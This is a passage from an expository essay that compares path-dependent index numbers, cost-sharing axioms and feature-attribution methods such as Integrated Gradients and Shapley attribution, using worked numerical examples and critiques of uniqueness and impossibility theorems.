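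where vᵢ is spending on good i and the superscripts 0 and 1 mark the two dates. Its weights can add up to less than one, which has an odd consequence. Suppose two goods both double in price from 1 to 2, while purchases of one rise from 1 to 4 and purchases of the other fall from 4 to 1. The weights are 7/15 and 6/15, and the index is 1.82, although every price has doubled. The related Sato-Vartia index uses budget shares and scales the weights to add up to one, so it gives 2. However, calculating it first for groups of goods and then for the total can give a different result from calculating it in one step. None of the index formulas that de Boer and Rodrigues compare has all the properties they look for.

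Researchers who study energy use and emissions rely heavily on these formulas, which they call LMDI (logarithmic mean Divisia index). For example, they might explain a country's emissions by the size of its economy, its mix of industries and the emissions per unit of output. De Boer and Rodrigues show that the additive method LMDI-I is Montgomery's formula, which energy researchers introduced in 1998 as their own refinement. The multiplicative version of LMDI-I is the Montgomery-Vartia index, and that of LMDI-II is the Sato-Vartia index.

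de Boer and Rodrigues consider the logarithmic mean safe for data with zeros, provided that a tiny positive number replaces each zero. This fails if both factors in a product start at zero, as the earlier example showed, but it works in the limit if only one does, because that factor then gets the whole change. The limit is slow to arrive, though. If one factor goes from 0.01 to 2 while the other goes from 1 to 3, the first gets 4.96 of the change of 5.99. Starting it at 10⁻²⁰ raises its attribution only to 5.86 out of 6. de Boer and Rodrigues advise against the method when a value changes sign, as final demand for petroleum, coal and gas did in one study they cite.

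### Chain drift

To compare many periods, statisticians often calculate an index between each period and the next and multiply the results, which is called chaining. Chaining keeps the weights up to date and handles the 2 or 3 percent of price quotes that, according to Diewert, disappear each month in many economies. The United States and Canada measure real GDP with a chained Fisher index, while EU countries use a chained Laspeyres index.

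A chained index can fail to return to its starting value even when all the prices and quantities it measures return to theirs. Suppose a household buys one unit each of two goods, A and B, which cost 2 and 1. In the second week, A is on sale at 1 and the household buys four units of it. In the third week, A's price and quantity return to their original values. B's price and quantity stay the same throughout.

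| Week | Price of A | Quantity of A | Chained Laspeyres | Chained Paasche | Chained Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 66.7 | 55.6 | 60.9 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 120 | 83.3 | 100 |

The Laspeyres index weights the price cut by the one unit bought before the sale, so the basket's cost falls from 3 to 2. It weights the later price rise by the four units bought during the sale, so the cost rises from 5 to 9. Multiplying 2/3 by 9/5 gives 1.2. After ten such sales, an index that started at 100 would stand at 619, even though prices had returned to where they started. The Paasche index weights each price change by the quantities bought after it, so it drifts downwards over the same sales.

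The Fisher index returns to 100 here because the two errors cancel, but this does not always happen. In Diewert's example, shoppers stock up on 5,000 units during the sale, buy only one unit in the next period, and return to their usual 10 in the period after that. All prices and quantities are then back at their starting values, but the chained Laspeyres index is 1.872 instead of 1, the Paasche is 0.512 and the Fisher is 0.979.

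More frequent data may not fix this. Hulten describes an economy that moves from one state to another along one path and returns along a different one. Even an exact Divisia index may not return to 100, and repeating the cycle can move the index to an arbitrary value.

One remedy that Diewert discusses is to compare every period directly with a fixed base. A Fisher index then no longer depends on the path, so it cannot drift, but it does depend on which period is the base, and that base becomes less relevant as products come and go. Another remedy is a multilateral index, which compares many periods together. The Australian Bureau of Statistics uses one with a rolling window so that it does not have to revise all its past figures when new data arrive.

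### An ideal or a defect?

Oulton regards Divisia indices as the ideal that official statistics should approximate. They split spending exactly into prices and quantities, and they give the same total whether a statistician aggregates industries in one step or several. He compares his approach to that of physicists studying heat, who treat matter as continuous although it consists of molecules, and then often solve their equations in discrete steps. Oulton accepts that the indices are path-dependent in general. For consumers whose tastes are not homothetic, he recommends modified indices that hold the standard of living fixed and do not depend on the path.

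Hillinger (2007), in *Measurement in Economics and Social Science*, considers the problem of path dependence solved. He argues that a comparison of two dates should depend only on those dates, so paths that move back and forth between them are irrelevant. He claims that on monotone paths the Divisia index always agrees with the Törnqvist index to second order in the size of the changes. The Törnqvist index weights each good's logarithmic price change by the average of its initial and final budget shares.

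Excluding wandering paths is reasonable, but the claim about monotone paths is wrong. Changing prices first gives the Laspeyres index and changing quantities first gives the Paasche index, and both paths are monotone. Suppose two goods start with prices and quantities of 1, and the price of one rises by 10% while its quantity falls by 10%. The Laspeyres price index is 1.0500 and the Paasche index is 1.0474, a gap of 0.0026. If the changes are 1% instead, the gap is 0.000025. Making the changes ten times smaller makes the gap about a hundred times smaller, whereas a third-order gap would become a thousand times smaller. Hillinger's proof treats each budget share as a smooth function of that good's own price, which fails when quantities change while prices stay fixed. His separate result for constant growth rates does not have this problem.

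Other economists see path dependence as a defect. Hulten (2009), in *Growth Accounting*, argues that an index is less useful if it can take several values for the same state. When the conditions for a unique answer fail, he writes, analysts can sometimes correct for the problem, but otherwise they must use more complex statistical methods or accept that their number may not be unique. The IMF chapter finds that Divisia's approach gives statistical agencies little guidance on which formula to use, partly because, as Balk showed, every two-period formula corresponds to some path. The choice remains contested, and Diewert (2026), in *On the Theory and Practice of Proper Indexes*, compares rival approaches using US consumption data for 2000–2025.

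A path-dependent index suits a historical question, such as how price changes affected spending as they happened. But for someone who wants to know whether prices are higher than a year ago, an index of 120 is wrong if prices are the same as they were then.

### Comparisons without a history

Economists also use these decompositions to compare groups of people. The best-known method is the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which Oaxaca and Blinder published separately in 1973. It splits a difference in average wages into a part due to characteristics such as experience and a part due to how employers reward those characteristics. Many readers take the second part, the "unexplained" gap, as a sign of discrimination.

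Suppose workers in group A have 10 years of experience on average, and each year adds $2 to their hourly wage. Workers in group B average 6 years, and each year adds $1.50. Experience then adds $20 an hour to wages in group A and $9 in group B, a gap of $11. Valued at group B's rate, the four extra years explain $6 of the gap and leave $5 unexplained. Valued at group A's rate, they explain $8 and leave $3. The unexplained share is therefore 45% at group B's rate and 27% at group A's. These two results again correspond to the two orders of changing one input at a time, with groups in place of dates. Changing both inputs together along a straight line gives $7 explained and $4 unexplained.

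Comparisons between countries raise the same difficulty. Hulten describes an early index of relative productivity whose results depended on which country served as the reference. A later version compares each country with an average of all of them, so no single country has to serve as the reference, although the average is still a baseline.

Prices and quantities follow an actual path between two dates, and statisticians can record points along it. No such path exists between two groups of workers, or between a neural network's baseline and its input. If the baseline is a black image and the input is a retinal scan, the half-dark scans on the straight line between them exist only because an analyst computes them. Using more of them makes the integral more accurate for that path but gives no reason to prefer the path.

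Hulten explains that growth accountants can infer the slopes of the production function from wages and other input prices, but only along the path that the economy actually took, so their results are local to that path. An analyst with access to a network can calculate its slopes at any input, and so along any path, but has no historical record to determine which path to use.

Some models do take inputs with a history. If a lender wants to know why an applicant's credit score has fallen since last year, last year's file is an obvious baseline, and the monthly files in between record the path. But if the lender wants to know why the applicant scores lower than an approved customer, there is no recorded path between the two files, because they belong to different people.

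## Theorems that single out one method

When there is no record of how the inputs changed, an analyst needs another reason to choose a path. Economists who study cost sharing look for that reason by stating axioms a method should satisfy and trying to prove that only one method satisfies them all.

### Sharing a joint cost

Suppose several departments share a computing centre and must divide its total cost, which is a function of how much computing each department demands. Most theorems about such problems start from two axioms. Additivity means that if the cost is the sum of two costs, such as electricity and repairs, each department's share is the sum of its shares of the two. Dummy means that a department whose demand has no effect on the cost pays nothing.

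Dummy and additivity exclude many simple rules. An equal split violates dummy, and a split in proportion to what each department would cost on its own violates additivity. As Sun and Sundararajan recount, Friedman proved in 2004 that every cost-sharing rule that satisfies both axioms is a path method or a weighted average of path methods. The Aumann-Shapley rule (IG with a baseline of zero) and the Shapley-Shubik rule (Shapley attribution) satisfy both axioms.

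Choosing between these two rules takes more axioms. In 1982, Billera and Heath, and separately Mirman and Tauman, singled out the Aumann-Shapley rule. They required that changing the units of measurement not affect the charges, and that all departments pay the same price per unit whenever the cost depends only on total demand. Suppose the cost is the cube of total demand, and two departments demand 1 unit and 3 units. The cost is 64, and the Aumann-Shapley rule charges 16 per unit, or 16 and 48. The Shapley-Shubik rule charges 19 and 45, which is 19 per unit for the smaller department and 15 per unit for the larger one.

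Friedman and Moulin singled out the Shapley-Shubik rule in 1999. They required monotonicity instead of an equal price, so a department never pays less because it demands more. The only rules that satisfy monotonicity, additivity, dummy, independence of units and a continuity condition for small demands are weighted averages of the one-at-a-time orders. Adding anonymity, which means the departments' names make no difference, makes the weights equal.

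IG violates monotonicity. Sundararajan and colleagues compare IG with Shapley attribution on the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero, and call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". At (1, 3), IG attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, which is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline, while Shapley attribution gives each input 0.5. But if x₁ rises to 4, the output rises to 3, and IG attributes all of it to x₂, which is now the smaller input along the line. The IG attribution to x₁ falls from 1 to 0, even though the increase in x₁ raised the output. Its Shapley attribution rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

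The change is also abrupt. IG attributes 2.9 to x₁ at (2.9, 3) and 0 to x₁ at (3.1, 3). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* proves that IG can be this sensitive in networks that take maxima or use ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The paper also bounds this sensitivity for models whose slopes change only gradually.

### Products and sums of products

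In attribution, unlike cost sharing, the inputs can start anywhere and the output can fall as well as rise. Sun and Sundararajan consider adapting a cost-sharing rule by computing the shares at the final point and subtracting the shares at the starting point. For the product x₁x₂, the shares are 3 and 3 at (2, 3) and 0.5 and 0.5 at (1, 1), so each input gets 2.5. But if only x₁ moves, from (1, 1) to (2, 1), this method attributes half of the change to x₂, which has not moved. Sun and Sundararajan therefore state axioms directly for changes between any two points.

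"Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions" concentrates on this class, which includes bills and other sums of products, because a theorem about all functions may not determine which method to use for the one function an analyst has. For example, the Aumann-Shapley rule violates monotonicity for some cost functions, but not when marginal costs rise with demand, so an analyst with a cost function of that kind cannot use monotonicity to choose between it and the Shapley-Shubik rule.

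The first theorem uses three axioms. One is additivity. Another is that an input gets zero attribution if it has no effect on the output between the two points. The third is that an input that rises between the points can't get a negative attribution if raising it never lowers the output there. On multilinear functions, every method that satisfies these axioms gives a weighted average of the attributions obtained by changing the inputs one at a time in each possible order.

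The proof is short with two inputs. Let A be the attribution to x₁ when the product x₁x₂ moves from (1, 1) to (2, 3). The product is the sum of x₁(x₂ − 1) and x₁. The term x₁ contributes 1 to A, so x₁'s attribution in x₁(x₂ − 1) is A − 1. Since x₂ is never below 1 here, raising x₁ never lowers x₁(x₂ − 1), so A − 1 cannot be negative. Since x₂ is also never above 3, the same argument applied to x₁(3 − x₂) shows that 3 − A cannot be negative. A therefore lies between 1, which is x₁'s attribution when it moves first, and 3, which is its attribution when it moves last. Every number in that range is a weighted average of the two.

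Additivity, dummy and completeness leave five numbers free with three inputs and 17 with four. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the possible weights on the orders have the same number of dimensions, and that any negative weight would produce a forbidden negative attribution for some function.

The theorem applies to every monotone path. In the running example, the logarithmic path attributes 1.93 to x₁, equivalent to a weight of about 53% on moving x₁ first and 47% on moving it last. Harrison and colleagues had conjectured that the orders produce the largest and smallest attributions for quadratic functions, and this theorem covers products of any number of factors. Calculating the attributions for every order therefore gives the most and the least that any monotone path could attribute to each input.

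These limits can fail for functions outside this class. One example is x₁x₂(1 − x₂), with the inputs moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Changing the inputs one at a time, in either order, attributes zero to x₁, because x₂(1 − x₂) is zero when x₂ is 0 or 1. On the straight line, x₂ passes through values where this factor is positive, so IG attributes 1/6 to x₁ and −1/6 to x₂.

Two further axioms reduce the weighted averages to a single method. Affine scale invariance requires the same weights for every pair of end points that differ in every input, because changing units and zero points can turn any such pair into (0, 0) and (1, 1). The logarithmic path fails this requirement, since its weight on moving x₁ first is 53% when the inputs go from (1, 1) to (2, 3) but 62% when they go from (1, 1) to (2, 9). Anonymity then requires equal weights on all orders.

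The running example shows how these axioms produce an answer. Let u and v be the fractions of their journeys that x₁ and x₂ have completed, so that x₁ = 1 + u and x₂ = 1 + 2v. Then

$$x_1x_2 = 1 + u + 2v + 2uv$$

The term u contributes 1 to x₁'s attribution, and 2v contributes 2 to x₂'s. In the term 2uv, u and v are interchangeable and both go from 0 to 1, so each input gets 1 by anonymity. The totals are 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂.

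IG and Shapley attribution both have all of these properties, so they must agree on every multilinear function. Sun and Sundararajan also give a fast way to compute the shared attributions. For a product of n factors, it takes on the order of n² steps, whereas trying every combination of old and new values would take 2ⁿ evaluations.

### Where IG and Shapley attribution disagree

IG and Shapley attribution agree on multilinear functions, and they still agree when a function of each single input is added. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the two methods agree for every pair of end points only if the function is the sum of a multilinear function and an additively separable one.

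Their proof uses the areas between paths. With two inputs, the methods agree if the mixed derivative has the same total on both sides of the straight line. Suppose this is true of every rectangle, and divide one rectangle into four equal quarters. The line crosses the lower-left and upper-right quarters, where the totals on either side are equal by assumption. The upper-left and lower-right quarters must therefore have equal totals. Chains of such quarters connect any two places in the plane, so the mixed derivative must be a constant c. The function is then c·x₁x₂ plus a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂. For more inputs, the argument applies to each pair while the others stay fixed.

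| Function | From | To | IG | Shapley attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | (1, 1) | (2, 3) | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| x₁/x₂ | (1, 1) | (2, 3) | 0.549 and −0.883 | 0.667 and −1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)³ | (0, 0) | (1, 3) | 16 and 48 | 19 and 45 |
| min(x₁, x₂) | (0, 0) | (1, 3) | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.990 and 0.010 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The ratio x₁/x₂ shows that IG's attributions depend on how an input is recorded. A car that travels x₁ miles at x₂ miles per gallon uses x₁/x₂ gallons. If the driver records gallons per mile instead, fuel use becomes a product, which is multilinear, and IG gives 0.667 and −1, the same as Shapley attribution. The trip and the fuel used are the same, but IG's attribution to distance rises from 0.549 to 0.667. Affine scale invariance does not prevent this, because it covers only changes of unit or zero point, and taking a reciprocal is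 neither.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, use x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ to argue for IG. From a baseline of zero, IG divides the output 100 to 1, in proportion to how many times each input appears in the product. They consider this equitable and call an equal split naive. The effects of small changes support the 100-to-1 split. At (1, 1), raising x₁ by 1% multiplies the output by 2.7, while raising x₂ by 1% multiplies it by only 1.01. But setting either input to zero makes the output zero, which is a reason to split it equally. IG would also split it equally if the model received x₁¹⁰⁰ as an input instead of computing it from x₁.

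### The 2017 claim about IG

Neural networks are rarely multilinear, so the 2011 theorem does not single out a method for them. To argue for IG, Sundararajan and colleagues cited Friedman's theorem for the claim that only path methods satisfy completeness, dummy, implementation invariance and linearity (additivity extended to weighted sums of models). They then argued that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. A method preserves symmetry if it gives equal attributions to any two inputs that have the same baseline value and the same actual value and can be swapped without ever changing the output. They conceded that Shapley attribution also meets these conditions if a method may average over several paths.

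Both parts of the argument have gaps. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* shows that Friedman's theorem does not carry over to networks. In cost sharing, the baseline is zero, costs never fall as demand rises, and nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so its attributions may have to be negative, and allowing this admits methods that Friedman's theorem excludes. In the running example, the detour through x₂ = 100 gives 100 to x₁ and −95 to x₂. A method that takes such detours satisfies all four of the 2017 axioms, but it is neither a monotone path method nor an average of such methods.

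The claim might still be true if "path methods" included averages over non-monotone paths. *A Rigorous Study* leaves a version of this as an open conjecture. It proves the narrower claim by adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that no input may get a negative attribution if the output never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the input. Together with completeness, linearity and dummy, this axiom allows only monotone path methods and their averages. Sun and Sundararajan had already used a similar axiom in 2011. The same gap affected two later uniqueness claims from 2020, one by Xu and colleagues and the other by Sundararajan and Najmi.

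The symmetry argument failed for a different reason. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out that the symmetry condition restricts the path only when two inputs start at the same value and end at the same value. They construct paths that are straight in that case and curved otherwise. Between (1, 1) and (2, 3), their path is x₁ = 1 + t², x₂ = 1 + t + t², which gives attributions of 2.17 and 2.83. They call the construction artificial and see no reason to use it in place of the straight line, but they show that symmetry alone does not exclude it.

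Lerma and Lucas's paths are not monotone for all end points, although they say otherwise. Between (0, 0) and (1, 5), for example, x₁ first falls well below zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a counterexample without this flaw, in which inputs that change more overall start more slowly. For the running example, their formula gives x₁ = 1 + t and x₂ = 1 + 2t⁴, with attributions of 1.4 and 3.6. They also try a stronger symmetry condition, which requires that swapping the two inputs' values swap their attributions, but paths other than the straight line still satisfy it.

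Lerma and Lucas also found a gap in the proof of completeness. The 2017 paper assumes only that the network's output is continuous and has slopes almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase meets that condition, but it climbs from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so adding up its slopes gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas close the gap by requiring that the output change at a bounded rate and have slopes at almost every point of the path.

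Simple networks can fail the condition on the path. For max(x₁, x₂), the slopes do not exist where the inputs are equal, so IG has no value along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Software usually returns numbers anyway. If a program takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, as many do, the formula ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ gives attributions of 0 and 1. The formula ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ computes the same function but gives 1 and 0. The attributions then depend on the implementation, although IG's are supposed to depend only on the function. Replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation gives 0.5 to each input under both formulas. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the attributions from such approximations converge to IG's when the slopes exist at almost every point on the line.

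### The repaired theorems

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four theorems that single out IG. Each uses a different set of axioms, and a different condition in each excludes Shapley attribution.

| Conditions that together leave only IG | Condition that excludes Shapley attribution |
|---|---|
| A single monotone path, symmetry, affine scale invariance | A single path |
| Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Proportionality |
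| Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | Symmetric monotonicity |
| Continuity under Taylor approximation, sharing by exponent | Sharing by exponent |

The theorem about single paths repairs the 2017 argument by adding affine scale invariance, which allows each input's units and zero point to be changed without affecting the attributions. If every input differs from its baseline value, such a change can set every baseline value to zero and every input value to one. The symmetry condition then applies to every pair of inputs, since they all start at the same value and end at the same value. If one input advanced further than another on some stretch of the path, the two would receive unequal attributions for a model that multiplied them and responded only on that stretch. All the inputs must therefore advance together, which makes the path straight, and converting back to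 the original units keeps it straight.

Affine scale invariance excludes the curved paths. Shapley attribution satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance, so only the restriction to one path excludes it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify this restriction by the amount of computation that many paths require. Needing less computation is a practical advantage, but it has no bearing on which attributions describe the model better.

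Proportionality requires each input's attribution to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. It corresponds to the old cost-sharing requirement of an equal price per unit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining a model. Dollars that several investors put into one fund are interchangeable, but a model's inputs usually measure different things.

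Still, proportionality is useful for models that turn a score into a probability. Suppose a logistic model, which converts any score to a value between 0 and 1, starts at a score of 0, and two inputs add 1 and 3 to it. The probability rises from 0.5 to 0.982. IG attributes 25% of that rise to the first input and 75% to the second, matching their shares of the score, while Shapley attribution gives them 27% and 73%. Someone who explains both the score and the probability may prefer IG because it gives the same proportions for both.

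Symmetric monotonicity, which comes from work by Young in 1985, constrains attributions by comparing slopes. If one model's slope with respect to an input is never greater than another model's slope with respect to a possibly different input, the first input's attribution per unit of movement must not be greater than the second's. If the slopes are equal everywhere, the attributions per unit must also be equal.

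This axiom gives the attributions in the running example. The slope of x₁x₂ with respect to x₁ is x₂. The function x₂²/2 has the same slope with respect to x₂, and since x₂ is its only input, x₂ gets the whole change of (9 − 1)/2 = 4. Because x₂ moves by 2, that is 2 per unit. In the product, x₁ must therefore also get 2 per unit, and because it moves by 1, its attribution is 2. The same comparison with x₁²/2 gives x₂ 1.5 per unit, and because x₂ moves by 2, its attribution is 3. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's general proof applies this kind of comparison to longer products, one term at a time.

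The axiom's appeal depends on whether a unit of one input is comparable to a unit of another. For an advertising bill, the slope with respect to clicks is in dollars per click and the slope with respect to the price per click is in clicks, so saying that one slope is larger than the other has no obvious meaning.

In the last theorem, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn write a model as a sum of products of the inputs' distances from the baseline, and divide each product among its inputs in proportion to their exponents. The continuity condition extends this division rule to functions that such sums approximate ever more closely. In the running example, the change in output is d₁ + d₂ + d₁d₂, where d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 2 are the distances moved. The product d₁d₂ is 2 and both exponents are 1, so each input gets 1 from it, for totals of 2 and 3.

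Adopting the selecting axiom comes close to assuming the conclusion. Shapley attribution divides every product of powers of inputs equally among those inputs, whatever their exponents, and an analyst who starts from that rule arrives at Shapley attribution instead. The theorem shows exactly how the methods differ, but it gives no independent reason to choose between them.

Sarpong and Commey still report the 2017 symmetry result without mentioning this dispute. They also say that every characterization of IG fixes the path in advance, but the last three theorems in the table do not. Those theorems start from all methods that take a model, an input and a baseline, and the proof derives the straight-line path.

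Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that one attribution method is best for all purposes, and suggest asking instead which of the less common axioms suits the application. Friedman and Moulin had already shown that no cost-sharing rule can have every desirable property.

### What the axioms are worth for a model

Affine scale invariance excludes the logarithmic path only because it requires attributions to stay the same when an input's zero point moves. Changing units doesn't affect the path, which uses growth ratios. A price of zero means free, so there is no reason to move the zero point. An analyst of prices and quantities could therefore require only that attributions not depend on units, which would still allow the logarithmic path for positive values.

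The requirement about zero points is useful for neural networks because engineers often subtract the average from each input and divide by its spread before training. Under affine scale invariance, an equivalent model that takes the original values gets the same attributions, as long as the engineer converts the baseline too.

Anonymity can be hard to justify when the analyst knows something about how the inputs are related. If a higher price caused a firm to order less, the analyst may want to credit the price with the effect of both changes on the output. Anonymity rules out using such knowledge because it lets a method treat two inputs differently only on the basis of their roles in the function and their starting and final values.

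*Interpretability*, by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes another axiom that singles out one method, this time for measuring how strongly one hidden layer of a network influences the next. The activations in a layer form a vector, which researchers can describe using any set of perpendicular axes. If one axis points along the vector, the components on all the other axes are zero. The axiom requires the component along the vector to get the entire attribution.

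With a baseline of zero, the straight line satisfies this requirement because the other components stay at zero. On a curved path, they leave zero and return, and for some functions they receive nonzero attributions. Apollo's proof sketch relies on Friedman's theorem in the same way as the 2017 paper, so it needs a similar repair. The axiom also does not transfer easily to ordinary inputs, because rotating their axes mixes quantities such as clicks and prices into ones that nobody measures, whereas rotating the axes of a hidden layer is a harmless change of description.

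Even completeness, which most of these theorems assume, has critics. A reader of Apollo's post argued that no sensible method is complete and that attributions do not need to be. Someone replied tentatively that numbers without some such limit hardly seem like attributions. Impossibility theorems for methods that are both complete and linear give the reader's doubt some support.

The theorems also take the list of inputs as given. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser who buys 100 clicks on search pages at $1 each and 100 clicks on other websites at 1 cent each. Later, both prices double and the number of clicks on other websites rises to 10,000, so spending increases from $101 to $400. If the two prices are separate inputs, IG and Shapley attribution both assign $150.50 of the increase to prices.

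If the inputs are instead the total number of clicks and the average price, the same methods attribute −$2,397 to price. The average price fell from 50.5 cents to about 4 cents because nearly all the clicks are now the cheap kind. Sun and Sundararajan recommend keeping the two prices separate and adding up the attributions afterwards. This is good advice because neither price fell, but their axioms do not require it, since both calculations satisfy them.

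All of these theorems also take the baseline as given. In cost sharing, this causes little trouble, because zero demand has a clear meaning and costs nothing to meet. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that most networks also have a natural baseline, at which the prediction is neutral. Apollo Research found no principled choice for hidden layers. Candidates include zero and the average activation over a dataset. But a layer's average activation often differs from what the network computes from the previous layer's average, so with averages as baselines, the attributions would not add up from layer to layer.

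In the running example, IG gives 2 and 3 from the baseline (1, 1) but 3 and 3 from (0, 0), and both splits satisfy every axiom in the repaired theorems. None of those axioms compares two baselines for the same model and input, so they provide no basis for choosing between the splits.

Some researchers average IG over many baselines instead of choosing one. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* adapts the axioms to this case, so that completeness means the attributions sum to the output minus the average output over the baselines. The researcher still has to choose the baselines and their weights.

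## Theorems that rule methods out

An analyst comparing several things at once can get contradictory results from different baselines. Economists ran into this problem when comparing living standards across countries. Suppose people in three countries buy two goods.

| Country | Prices | Quantities | Cost of its basket at A's or C's prices | Cost of its basket at B's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
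| A | 1 and 2 | 8 and 2 | 12 | 18 |
| B | 2 and 1 | 5 and 4 | 13 | 14 |
| C | 1 and 2 | 2 and 6 | 14 | 10 |

At country A's or country C's prices, C consumes the most and A the least. At country B's prices, A consumes the most and C the least. Fisher's index compares two countries at each one's prices and takes the geometric mean of the two results. By this measure, A consumes 9% more than B, B consumes 14% more than C, and C consumes 17% more than A, so no ranking of the three countries agrees with all three comparisons.

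Drechsler (1973), in *Weighting of Index Numbers in Multilateral International Comparisons*, names the two requirements that conflict here. Characteristicity means the weights should be typical of the countries being compared. Circularity means that comparing two countries directly should give the same result as comparing them through a third. Drechsler concludes that the requirements always conflict, that the best indices for two countries fail circularity, and that the choice of compromise depends largely on the purpose of the comparison.

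Fisher's index passes seven of the eight standard tests that Diewert lists for a quantity index, failing only circularity. One way to force consistency is to choose a base country and compare every other country with it. But then the richest country is C if A is the base, A if B is the base, and B if C is the base. Diewert points out that results from this kind of index generally change with the base.

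Diewert also recounts a theorem that Eichhorn published in 1978. If there is more than one good, no formula can always express total spending as a price level that depends only on prices times a quantity level that depends only on quantities. In the table, such a formula would require the ratio of A's quantity level to C's to be both 12/14, at A's prices, and 18/10, at B's prices, although the quantities are the same.

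### Four modest conditions

*An impossibility theorem concerning multilateral international comparison of volumes* (van Veelen, 2002) proves that no index can avoid these contradictions if it has to meet four conditions for all possible prices and quantities. The theorem covers any method that gives each country a single number, as long as there are at least three countries and two goods. It concerns only how the numbers rank the countries, not how large the differences between them are.

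| Condition | What it requires | A method that violates only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | If one country ranks above another, a small enough change in the data does not reverse them | Rank countries by fixed weights and use actual prices only to break ties |
| Dependence on prices | Quantities alone do not always determine the ranking | Use the same fixed weights whatever the prices are |
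| More of everything | A country that consumes more of every good ranks higher | Convert each country's spending at exchange rates |
| Independence | The ranking of two countries depends only on their own prices and quantities | Value every basket at the first country's prices |

The proof first shows that a method with the other three properties must rank countries by a score that depends only on each country's own prices and quantities. Suppose the same basket scores lower at some prices than at others, and a country with the lower-scoring prices has slightly more of every good than the basket contains. If the difference is small enough, continuity keeps its score below that of a country with the original basket and the higher-scoring prices. But the first country consumes more of everything, so it should rank higher. The score therefore cannot depend on prices, which violates the remaining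 property.

With only two countries, independence is automatic, and Fisher's index meets the other three conditions. The four conditions become incompatible once there is a third country. Van Veelen notes that the theorem also applies to comparisons between years.

Economists can still build useful indices for comparing many countries. In 1997, Dowrick and Quiggin extended Fisher's index to many countries and kept a range of its desirable properties. *Multilateral Indices* (Quiggin and van Veelen, 2007) discusses the apparent conflict between that index and the theorem. The theorem rules out only an index that meets all four conditions for every possible set of data.

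Cost sharing has a similar limit. *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1995) shows that a method satisfying additivity and dummy can satisfy at most two of four further axioms: independence of units, monotonicity, an equal price per unit, and a cap on each participant's share when demands are interchangeable. Only three pairs are possible. The Shapley-Shubik rule satisfies independence of units and monotonicity, the Aumann-Shapley rule satisfies independence of units and an equal price, and serial cost sharing satisfies monotonicity and the cap.

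Serial cost sharing splits the cost of the departments' first units equally and bills the larger department for the rest. In the earlier example, where two departments demand 1 and 3 units and the cost is the cube of total demand, it charges them 4 and 60. A method that charges an equal price per unit and satisfies monotonicity must violate additivity or dummy.

### Inferring a model's behaviour from its attributions

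None of these results addresses what someone can learn about a model from its attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis-testing problem. A user sees an attribution to one input and wants to choose between two hypotheses about the model near the actual input, such as whether the output rises or falls when a loan applicant's income increases slightly. The user may apply any rule to the attribution, including a randomized one, but has no other information about the model.

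Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all the models that fit the hypothesis. A user who ignores the attribution and rejects the first hypothesis 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Any such guessing gives a total of 1, and the theorem is that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution method can do better:

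$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

"Complete" has its usual meaning here, and the user may average over several baselines. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) notes that definitions often require completeness for every baseline. The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues uses completeness only for the user's chosen baseline, so the theorem still applies if the user switches to another baseline outside the neighbourhood of interest.

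Here, a method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of one input each, it gives each input the attribution that input would get if its own function were the whole model. This condition is narrower than the linearity axiom in the theorems about IG. IG and SHAP are both complete and, in this sense, linear.

The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of models. For any behaviour the user wants to detect near the input, the class must include models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. If the behaviour near the input is also piecewise linear, a large enough ReLU network can represent such a model exactly. The class of linear models is too small, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere. Finally, some of the baseline's weight must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. A black baseline image for a photograph usually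 meets this requirement.

A model with one input is enough to show how the proof works. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 3, and suppose the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls between 2 and 4. One model is f(x) = x. Another is g(x) = 2x up to x = 2 and 6 − x after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 3 at the input, so completeness gives the input an attribution of 3 in each model, even though f rises between 2 and 4 and g falls.

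Suppose the user rejects "rising" with probability r after seeing an attribution of 3. Specificity is then at most 1 − r because of the first model, and sensitivity is at most r because of the second, so their sum is at most 1.

The reverse can also happen. A model that equals 10 − 4x up to x = 2 and x after that matches the first model between 2 and 4. Its attribution is −7, because its output falls from 10 at the baseline to 3 at the input.

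Bilodeau and colleagues build their counterexamples for models with several inputs by adding together functions like these, one per input. The counterexamples have no interactions between inputs, so every path gives the same attributions. A better path or a better rule for dividing interactions therefore cannot solve the problem.

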